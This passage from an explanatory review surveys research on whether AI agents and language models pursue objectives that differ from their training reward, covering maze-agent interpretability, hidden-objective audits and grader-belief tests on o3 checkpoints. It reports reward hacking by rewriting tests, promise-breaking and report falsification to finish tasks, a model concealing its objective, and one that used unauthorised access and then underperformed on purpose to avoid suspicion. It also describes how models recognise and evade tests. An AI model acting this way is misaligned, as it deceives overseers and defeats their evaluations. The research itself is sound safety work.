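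The "go up" signal is closer to the source of the divergence than the top-right vector is, because it matched the reward in training, failed to match it elsewhere and affected what the agent did. But it represents an action rather than a destination. The edit also prevented only about a fifth of the failures, and channel 73 showed the same pattern for "go right". The agent's tendency to head for the corner may come from many such signals, in which case the network might not represent the corner as a target anywhere.

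Two further studies suggest that the agent's pull towards the corner is real but inconsistent. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the cheese from a maze, and the agent still headed for the corner, moving up with a probability above 80 per cent. To test whether it was simply biased towards moving up, they built a maze in which the route to the corner began with a step left, and it went left with a probability of 96 per cent. *Exploring shard like behavior* describes a test with no walls or cheese, in which the agent headed for the corner only near the edges and its movements in the middle looked arbitrary. But a maze without walls is unlike anything in training, so the agent may have been less competent there.

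The next table sets the two candidate objectives against the five conditions for a mismatch between an agent's internal objective and its training reward.

| Condition | Cheese | Top-right corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Located in the network | Eleven channels follow it | A difference across a whole layer, and "go up" and "go right" signals near the output |
| 2. Agrees with the reward in training | Yes | Roughly, since the cheese was always near the corner |
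| 3. Some input separates it from the reward | No, because the reward pays for cheese everywhere | Yes, at decision squares |
| 4. The agent follows it competently there | Does not apply | In some mazes, though in others it stops short |
| 5. Editing it changes behaviour as predicted | Often, with one number | Adding the vector works, subtracting it does not |

Neither candidate objective, reaching the cheese or reaching the corner, meets all five criteria. The evidence that the objective is represented in an identifiable part of the network is strongest for the cheese. The evidence that the objective differs from the training reward concerns only the corner.

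### A motive or a belief about the cheese

Mini and colleagues call the circuits around the eleven channels "goal-motivation circuits". A reader of their first write-up asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation when it might just record where the agent thinks the cheese is. Moving the cheese changes channel 55, but it should change only an agent's beliefs, not its desires.

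The team replied that a motivation has to be built out of simpler parts that are not themselves motivations. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant whatever part of the network attracts the agent to a target that normally follows the cheese. Channel 55 belongs to that part, so changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location counts as redirecting the motivation. The reader accepted that motives reduce to simple operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. Such an agent might make complicated plans, and nobody could be sure what it would do with a false belief. The team agreed.

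Some of Mini and colleagues' own results favour the reader's interpretation. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Both results would be expected if the vector contained the information "cheese here". This interpretation also explains why adding the vector did nothing, since the cheese was already in the network's input. In a few mazes, though, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese led to different behaviour, so the explanation is incomplete.

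The later study trained probes to detect whether an otherwise empty maze contained cheese. They were almost perfectly accurate in most layers, wherever the mouse was, and at the layer that Mini and colleagues had studied, a single activation was enough. Yet the cheese affected the agent's movements only when it was nearby, and its effect on the later layers faded once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. The network evidently detects distant cheese without acting on it, so representing the cheese's location is not enough to make the agent pursue it. Something later in the network must determine how much that information affects the agent's movements. The strongest response to nearby cheese was in a layer that feeds both the actor and the critic, so it may partly reflect predicted reward rather than the choice of action.

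Editing channel 55 cannot settle whether the channels encode a belief about the cheese's location or a motive to reach it, because a false belief would send the agent to the same place as a new target. Researchers would need an edit that sends the agent somewhere else while a separate readout still gives the cheese's true location. The answer matters less for whether the agent's objective differs from its training reward, since neither possibility shows a difference. If the channels encode a belief, nobody has located an objective in this network, and if they encode a motive, it is a motive to get cheese, which is what training rewarded.

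### One goal or several

The original maze experiments suggested that the agent had simply learned to go to the corner. Mini and colleagues think it has several goals, which are active in different contexts. This fits shard theory, a proposal that reinforcement learning gives an agent a collection of influences on its decisions, each activated by particular situations.

The paper's best argument is that going to the top-right region would not have earned full reward in training, because the agent still had to find the cheese once it got there. An agent trained to reach the cheese almost every time must therefore have learned something about cheese as well as about the corner. In the tests, the same network goes to nearby cheese in one maze and to the corner in another.

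A defender of a single objective can reply that one objective may value two things. Suppose the agent values the cheese at $V_c$ and the corner at $V_k$, and discounts both by a factor $\gamma$ per step. At a decision square $a$ steps from the cheese and $b$ steps from the corner, it should choose the cheese if

$$V_c\,\gamma^{a}>V_k\,\gamma^{b},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad b-a>\frac{\log(V_k/V_c)}{\log(1/\gamma)}$$

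Such an agent would go to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others without changing its objective. Its choice would depend only on the number of steps, so straight-line distances should make no difference once the steps are the same. Yet the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner was the most useful of the three features, and it kept its strong negative effect in a larger regression that also included the number of steps between them. This rule does not explain why the agent is drawn to cheese near where cheese used to be.

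One result in the larger regression supports the rule. With the other distances held fixed, the agent was more likely to choose the cheese when there were more steps between the cheese and the corner, as the rule predicts when the corner is further away. The researchers dismiss this result because the same feature has the opposite effect when used alone and several of the features are strongly correlated. They also considered a more complex single objective, in which the agent gains value on every turn from being near the corner and gets a fixed bonus for the cheese. They doubted that it would fit but had not tested it.

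Trim and Grayston also tested whether the mouse treats the corner as a stage on the way to the cheese. They put the mouse in the corner and the cheese in the bottom-left. If so, the mouse should then have headed for the cheese. It moved down with a probability of about 51 per cent and left, towards the cheese, with a probability below 10 per cent. This is evidence against the idea, but it comes from only one maze.

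Another reader argued that the mixture of goals might come from a weak training method. He offered even odds that DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would produce an agent that got the cheese in more than 90 per cent of test mazes. The team answered that this network was already large for its task. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, each with a differently sized cheese region. In all 13 networks with regions of 3 by 3 or larger, cheese further from the corner was less attractive. The two networks with the smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares. "Go to the corner" may be an adequate description of those two, so the disagreement depends partly on which network is being described.

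A claim of divergence has to specify the context, but it doesn't have to settle whether the cheese or the corner is the agent's main goal. This agent departs from its training reward mainly when the cheese is far from both the corner and the mouse.

### Predictions made in advance

The team recorded private predictions throughout the project to guard against hindsight. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which Turner posted under the name TurnTrout, also invited outsiders to predict the findings. The team had by then finished its first round of experiments but had published none of the results, so the readers were predicting findings that the researchers already knew. One reader, however, had discussed the results with the team.

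| Question | Readers' probabilities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network plan towards a single objective? | 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80% | The team concluded that it has several goals. |
| Will the team find at least two sub-policies, one for cheese and one for the corner? | 60% to 85% | Yes, in the team's judgement. |
| Are some influences on its decisions stored in an obviously interpretable form? | Mostly 50% to 90% | Yes, in channel 55. |
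| Can editing at most 0.01% of activations steer it to a range of places in 75% of mazes? | 1% to 40% | Partly. Editing one activation, 0.003% of the layer, often worked, but nobody reported the share of mazes. |

Readers predicted the researchers' findings fairly well and were more doubtful about how easily the researchers could control the network. But the answers to the first two questions depended on the team's interpretation, and the disputes above show that others could interpret the same results differently. One reader gave a 99 per cent probability to "something else weirder" than either one objective or several contextual ones, and no later finding clearly refutes that.

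The predictions about distances were easier to check. One reader gave a 90 per cent chance that the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner would matter, 73 per cent for the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and 70 per cent for the straight-line distance between those two. All three effects held up in the regression. The reader gave only 35 and 32 per cent to the two distances from the decision square to the top-right square, and neither predicted the agent's choices on its own. The reader was most confident, at 92 per cent, about the number of steps between the cheese and the corner, but that effect did not hold up, because it changed sign when the regression included other features.

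Turner also gave a 30 per cent chance that his first idea for a top-right vector would work, and it did. Before looking at the other 14 networks, he gave an 80 per cent chance that subtracting a cheese vector would visibly work in at least seven of them. It worked in nearly all. The result was ambiguous for the network trained with the cheese in a 2 by 2 region, and meaningless for the one trained with the cheese always in the same square, because that network had never gone out of its way for cheese.

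## Testing language models, including those that pursue reward itself

In a maze, researchers can move the cheese and watch where the mouse goes. They can't easily do the same with a language model that has learned to write whatever its grader scores highly, because the grader is a program that usually appears nowhere in the conversation. They therefore test for such objectives indirectly. They can leave some cases out of training and check whether the model extends its behaviour to them, or they can change what the model believes its grader rewards and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

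### Errors left out of training

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test with held-out cases. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that has learned to score answers as humans would. The researchers invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even in an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described all 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They tested it on the other five and on new errors that they introduced only during the test.

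The model also exploited errors that it had never practised exploiting. This is hard to explain if it had learned only separate habits, which would give it no reason to acquire new ones. The 47 trained behaviours included adding chocolate to recipes, recommending films and writing numbers with unnecessary decimal places, and nothing connected them except the model's belief that reward models score them highly. An objective of getting high scores from reward models would explain the new behaviours, because the documents had described which other behaviours earn high scores.

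However, the documents might have taught some of these behaviours directly. A model that has read a lot about chocolate in recipes may add chocolate without pursuing any score. Researchers can check this by measuring how often the model exploits the held-out errors after reading the documents, and again after training on the other errors. If the rate is higher the second time, the documents alone cannot explain the increase.

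Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made this comparison with Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They used the same documents, again held out five errors, and wrote 100 questions for each error they tested. Compared with when it had been trained only on the documents, the model exploited the held-out errors more often after training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, and less often after training only to imitate the high-scoring answers.

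Imitation may have taught habits while the paired answers taught an objective, but the researchers suspect a flaw in their data. They tried to remove every example in which the model could have exploited a held-out error. If their filter missed some in which the model did not exploit the error, imitation would have taught it to leave those errors alone. A model with a general objective can therefore fail on held-out cases because training taught it exceptions.

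In another check, the researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that a reward model favoured some feature of an answer, such as bullet points. Other versions of that article attributed the preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model that pursues high scores from reward models should follow the reward model's preference more often than the mathematician's. In the Haiku model, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama model, it grew only slightly and the confidence intervals largely overlapped, so the evidence that Llama was pursuing reward-model scores in particular is weaker.

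In both models, the researchers planted the objective by writing the documents, choosing the errors and training the models to exploit them. The results show that a held-out test can detect such an objective, but not that ordinary training produces one. They also don't clearly show that the objective differs from the training reward. In the Llama replication, the score used to select training answers counted how many errors each answer exploited, so a model that exploits a held-out error seems to be doing what the same score would have rewarded. The test distinguishes an objective from a set of habits, but distinguishing that objective from the training reward would take another test, such as one with an error that the documents describe but the training score penalises.

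### What the internal features added

Anthropic's researchers also trained the Haiku model to hide its objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Only the three teams with access to the training data succeeded.

Some teams used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into thousands of "features", each of which tends to be active in a recognisable kind of context. On the fastest team, a single researcher found the revealing training documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. The researchers found the documents just as easily when they searched the training data for passages similar in meaning to the same sentence. The active features may therefore have reflected little more than the topic of the prompt, although they seemed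 to expose knowledge that the model was hiding.

Starting with the model's behaviour produced a stronger result. When the researchers searched the training data using one of the model's chocolate omelette recipes, they found only more recipes. Yet some of the features active while the model wrote such a recipe represented reward-model errors, a subject that the text alone would not have suggested. By turning them on and off, the researchers established that these features were a cause of the added chocolate.

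What the features represent is less clear. As with the maze network's cheese channels, they could encode a belief (that reward models score chocolate highly) or the motive to act on it. Turning the features off would remove chocolate from the model's output in either case, so that test can't distinguish the two.

Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature in the Llama model that was active both when the model exploited several unrelated errors and when it read the documents about them. In the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry and machine learning. The researchers did not report intervening on the feature, so it may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

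### Instilling a belief about the grader

The held-out test works because researchers first taught the model a long list of errors. To test a model whose objective nobody chose, they can change its beliefs instead. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in the July 2026 study, where a late version of o3 kept or broke its promises depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in deployment. A model that earns high rewards through habit alone does not count as reward-seeking.

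The researchers changed the model's beliefs through synthetic document finetuning, which means training a finished model further on invented documents. Stating a belief in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might not have believed it or might have recognised it as part of a test. The researchers first described a world in which, for example, the grader rewards a certain style of code. A language model broke this description into facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers then trained the model under test to predict these documents, much as it had been trained on ordinary text originally. The documents covered what each party rewards or prefers but never how AI models respond, because the model might otherwise have copied the response without caring about the grader.

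Most of the beliefs were about Python programming style, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop, whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let them stop the program. The researchers chose these features because neither option is more correct than the other, so a change in the model's choice should show whose preference it is following.

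A single belief is not enough to reveal whom a model is trying to please. If a model comes to believe that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users want comprehensions too. The researchers' first test therefore could not distinguish between the three models they had trained to please different parties. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents about an invented European law that required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

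The researchers solved this by making two parties want opposite things and training two mirrored copies of the model. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops. In the other's, the grader rewards loops while users prefer comprehensions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, define the grader gap as

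$$\text{grader gap}=R_1-R_2$$

Here $R_1$ is the share of answers that contain a feature, such as comprehensions, in the copy that believes the grader rewards that feature, and $R_2$ is the share in the mirrored copy, which believes the other party prefers it. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of answers and the mirrored copy uses them in 20 per cent, the grader gap is 60 percentage points. A model that ignores both parties and uses comprehensions in 70 per cent of answers has a gap of zero, and one that follows the other party has a negative gap. Exposure to so much text about comprehensions might make any model use them more, but this affects both copies and should largely cancel out.

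When a rate is already close to 0 or 100 per cent, it has little room to change, so a simple difference can hide a strong effect. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore used the difference in log-odds,

$$\Delta_f=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

with $R_1$ and $R_2$ slightly adjusted so that neither is exactly 0 or 1.

### How the gap changed during o3's training

The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints of o3, saved at different times during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented European law. The law served as a control because a model has little reason to care about it. For each checkpoint, they finetuned 36 models to cover every combination of six pairs of parties, three style features and two mirrored copies, making 144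 models in all. They tested each model on 14 sets of coding tasks, with about 300 answers per set.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the researchers set against the grader. In pairs that did not include the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, or more willing to obey whichever party the documents described, those gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's favour was large on short programming tasks and on a task that involved breaking a promise. It was smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

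For each pair that included the grader, the researchers calculated a probability of almost exactly 1 that the average gap had increased. The calculation accounts for chance variation between answers but not between finetuning runs, because they finetuned only one model for each setting. In an earlier check on a smaller model, they repeated one setting five times, and the rates fell within 6 percentage points of each other. But any two of the five document sets shared more than 80 per cent of their documents, so fully independent runs might vary more. The four checkpoints also come from a single training run, and another run might not show the same trend.

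The honesty results followed the same pattern. To complete one task, the model needed administrator rights to a tool, which it could get only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. The late checkpoint's promise-breaking rate differed by 78 percentage points between the two beliefs, compared with 16 for the early checkpoint. In log-odds, these gaps are about 4.2 and 0.75. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap on a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

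Before finetuning on any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewarded completion. The documents therefore changed its behaviour mainly when they gave it the opposite belief, as one would expect if it already assumed that graders reward completion. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting rate. The researchers suspect that reading about honesty made the model more honest in general. Comparing the early checkpoint only before and after finetuning might have led to the mistaken conclusion that rewarding completion makes models keep their promises. Comparing the mirrored copies with each other avoids this mistake.

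### Checking the test on known cases

A test that always pointed to the grader would have produced some of the same results, so the researchers also tried it on models when they already knew which party each was trying to please. They began with the three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that they had trained to please different parties. The test identified all three correctly on the short Python tasks, where the grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

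On the three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model itself, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and loyalty to users was the hardest to instil. When asked directly whom it served, the user-pleasing model named users 82 per cent of the time, while the other two named their own party 99 and 94 per cent of the time. The explanation is plausible, but it means that a model can score as grader-leaning even after training to serve users. The change from the original model is a more reliable measure, since the gaps did move towards users.

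A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward hack. Both had learned to pass coding tasks by rewriting the tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in the retrained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the retrained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so a narrow habit of tampering with test files would not explain why these models were more influenced by what the grader liked.

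Redwood's researchers had the impression that the gpt-oss-120b model had become more inclined to reward hack than the Kimi model, which is consistent with gpt-oss-120b showing the larger change. But with only two models, a random ranking would have matched their impression half the time. The Kimi model may also have changed less because the documents were about OpenAI, which did not develop it.

### What a readout would add

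The grader gap measures how much a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues intervened by training the model's weights, so nobody knows which internal representations mediated the effect. They did not read any objective from the model's activations.

This makes a small gap hard to interpret. On complex tasks, the finetuned models often failed to use their new beliefs, even when they could state them correctly if asked. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up post to the study, suggests that a model may not consider the implanted facts while working on a difficult task. Running a probe for the belief during the task could show whether it was active. A small gap would be evidence against reward-seeking if the belief was active but did not affect the model's behavior, and would reveal almost nothing if the belief was inactive.

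Finetuning can also change more than the intended belief. Before finetuning, the three models with known loyalties served their own party in about 70 per cent of test scenarios. Afterwards, they did so in between 37 and 46 per cent, which was still about three times as often as they served either of the other parties. In a hypothetical example from the follow-up post, researchers finetune a model on documents that contain its developer's administrator password, and the model then uses the password to try to escape. The model might have had the goal of escaping all along, or the finetuning might have undone some of its safety training. The post recommends running the original and finetuned models on many unrelated prompts and checking whether the implanted belief explains every difference between them.

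The mirrored copies would also help researchers separate a belief from an objective, which was difficult in the maze network. The two copies have opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, but if the model's objective is to please the grader, both should have it. A direction in the activations that reverses between the copies is therefore a candidate for the belief. The representation of the objective should be the same in both copies and should influence the late checkpoint's behaviour more than the early one's.

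Researchers could fit both readouts on the style tasks, then use them without refitting to predict which copy would break its promise in the honesty task. They could then edit the representations of the belief and the objective separately. Reversing the belief should make each copy behave like the other. Suppressing the objective should make the two copies behave alike while leaving their ability to write working code intact. If the copies still behaved differently, the supposed objective would not be what connects beliefs about the grader to behaviour.

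Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a more limited experiment of this kind. Suppressing the model's representations of being graded mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. So a representation can affect behaviour without controlling the most important choices.

### Where pursuing reward differs from the training reward

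A CoinRun agent loses reward when it runs past the coin. But a model that pursues its grader's approval, and knows what the grader rewards, loses no reward in graded situations, because the same actions serve both its objective and the training reward. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish its objective from the training reward by testing only in graded situations. The table shows where different actions would serve the two, for a hypothetical model that earns a reward in training whenever its code passes a set of tests.

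| Situation | Training reward favours | Developer wants | A model that pursues the grader's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader runs sound tests | Code that passes | Correct code | Writes correct code |
| The grader runs tests that the model can rewrite | Anything that passes, including with rewritten tests | Correct code | May rewrite the tests |
| The model believes that nobody will grade its work | Code that would pass | Correct code | Has no particular reason to write correct code |
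| The model believes that a new grader rewards only brevity | Code that would pass | Correct code | Writes short code, even if it fails |

When a model can rewrite the tests, the grader's approval can differ from what the developer wants, but it still matches the training reward. In the last two situations, the grader's approval can differ from the training reward, because the reward function as written would still assign the code a value if someone ran it.

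Giving the grader different standards makes a better test than removing the grader. When no grader is present, the objective "get the grader's approval" doesn't predict any particular behavior. The model might stop trying, or it might write good code out of habit, and neither would be strong evidence about what it pursues when a grader returns. When the grader has different standards, the objective predicts that the model will try to meet them. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

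That answer went against the user's request, but the researchers did not check how o3's training reward would have scored it, so it is unclear whether the answer diverged from that reward. The same is true of the broken promises. If the training reward favoured completing tasks, the late checkpoint earned more reward by breaking its promise than by keeping it. It would then have departed from the training reward only when it behaved better because it wrongly believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

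Reward-seeking could also explain behaviour that researchers might attribute to many other objectives. If a language model flatters users, researchers might conclude that its objective is to please them. But if graders gave flattery high scores in training, a model whose objective is high scores would also flatter users. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to find or create a case in which users want flattery but the grader penalises it, or the reverse. Good behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. A model that is honest in every graded test may have honesty as an objective, or it may have learned that graders reward honesty.

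A grader gap would also be equally large whether a model wants approval for its own sake or because a low score would lead its developers to modify it and frustrate some other goal. To distinguish these cases, the follow-up post proposes changing the model's beliefs about whether graders can affect its long-term goals. A model that values approval for its own sake should keep seeking it from a grader it believes is powerless, while one that uses approval as a means should stop.

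Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least roughly as plausible and carry different risks. The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode. A test that offers only "the grader" as an alternative to users and developers could also label models with these other motivations as reward-seekers. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge the related possibility that a party or standard they did not include, such as OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour, might influence the model more than the grader does.

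### When a model recognises the test

Shah and colleagues' hypothetical deceptive system behaves well in training because it predicts that training would penalise anything else. A model can cause the same problem for researchers without a secret long-term plan, as long as it recognises a test and has a goal that depends on the result.

Højmark and colleagues found examples of this when they described the grader's preferences in the prompt instead of instilling them through documents. One model noticed that the grader and users disagreed, and sided with users because it decided graders would reward that. Another called the grader's stated preference a trap. GPT-5.5 also treated the contrast as a test and wrote code in the users' preferred style. The researchers selected these transcripts, so we can't tell from them how common such reasoning is. But the first example shows that a model can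 choose the user's option because it is seeking reward.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this weakens a clean result. Suppose a reward-seeking model recognises 80 per cent of scenarios as tests and behaves well in all of them, but cheats in 90 per cent of the rest. The probability that it behaves well in a given scenario is

$$0.8+0.2\times0.1=0.82$$

A model that never cheats always behaves well, and the reward-seeker behaves well with probability 0.82, so good behaviour in one scenario favours the honest model by only 1/0.82, or about 1.2 to 1. If the reward-seeker never recognised tests, the same result would favour the honest model by 10 to 1. Running the same scenario hundreds of times would add little evidence, because a model that recognises the test once will probably recognise it again.

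A model's written reasoning only partly shows whether it is pursuing reward. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about their grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. If both figures cover the same transcripts, the models took such actions without mentioning the grader in at least 7 per cent. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's findings, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. An unremarkable score can also be part of an attempt to satisfy whoever is checking. In another case from Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because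 a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Evidence from inside the network therefore matters more when a model may recognise the test. Researchers could use a probe to detect when the model seems to recognise a test, then give little weight to good behaviour in those runs and more in the others. They could also suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and run the same scenarios again. If a model that had behaved well then started to cheat, and control edits of the same size had no effect, its earlier good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test.

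Researchers also need to check these readings against the model's behaviour. A probe fitted on obvious tests may respond to formal wording or tidy formatting, and a low reading on a subtle test may mean only that the probe missed it. Researchers can train a model to behave differently in tests, then check whether the probe's readings predict when its behaviour changes in kinds of scenarios not used to fit the probe. A readout of the model's objective must likewise predict what the model does in situations that it takes to be real.

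Instilling beliefs through documents avoids one source of suspicion, because the prompt contains no statement for the model to question. Højmark and colleagues searched their models' answers for explicit doubts about the instilled beliefs and found no clear examples. They are less confident about future models, which may detect the change to their beliefs and hide the preferences the test is meant to reveal.
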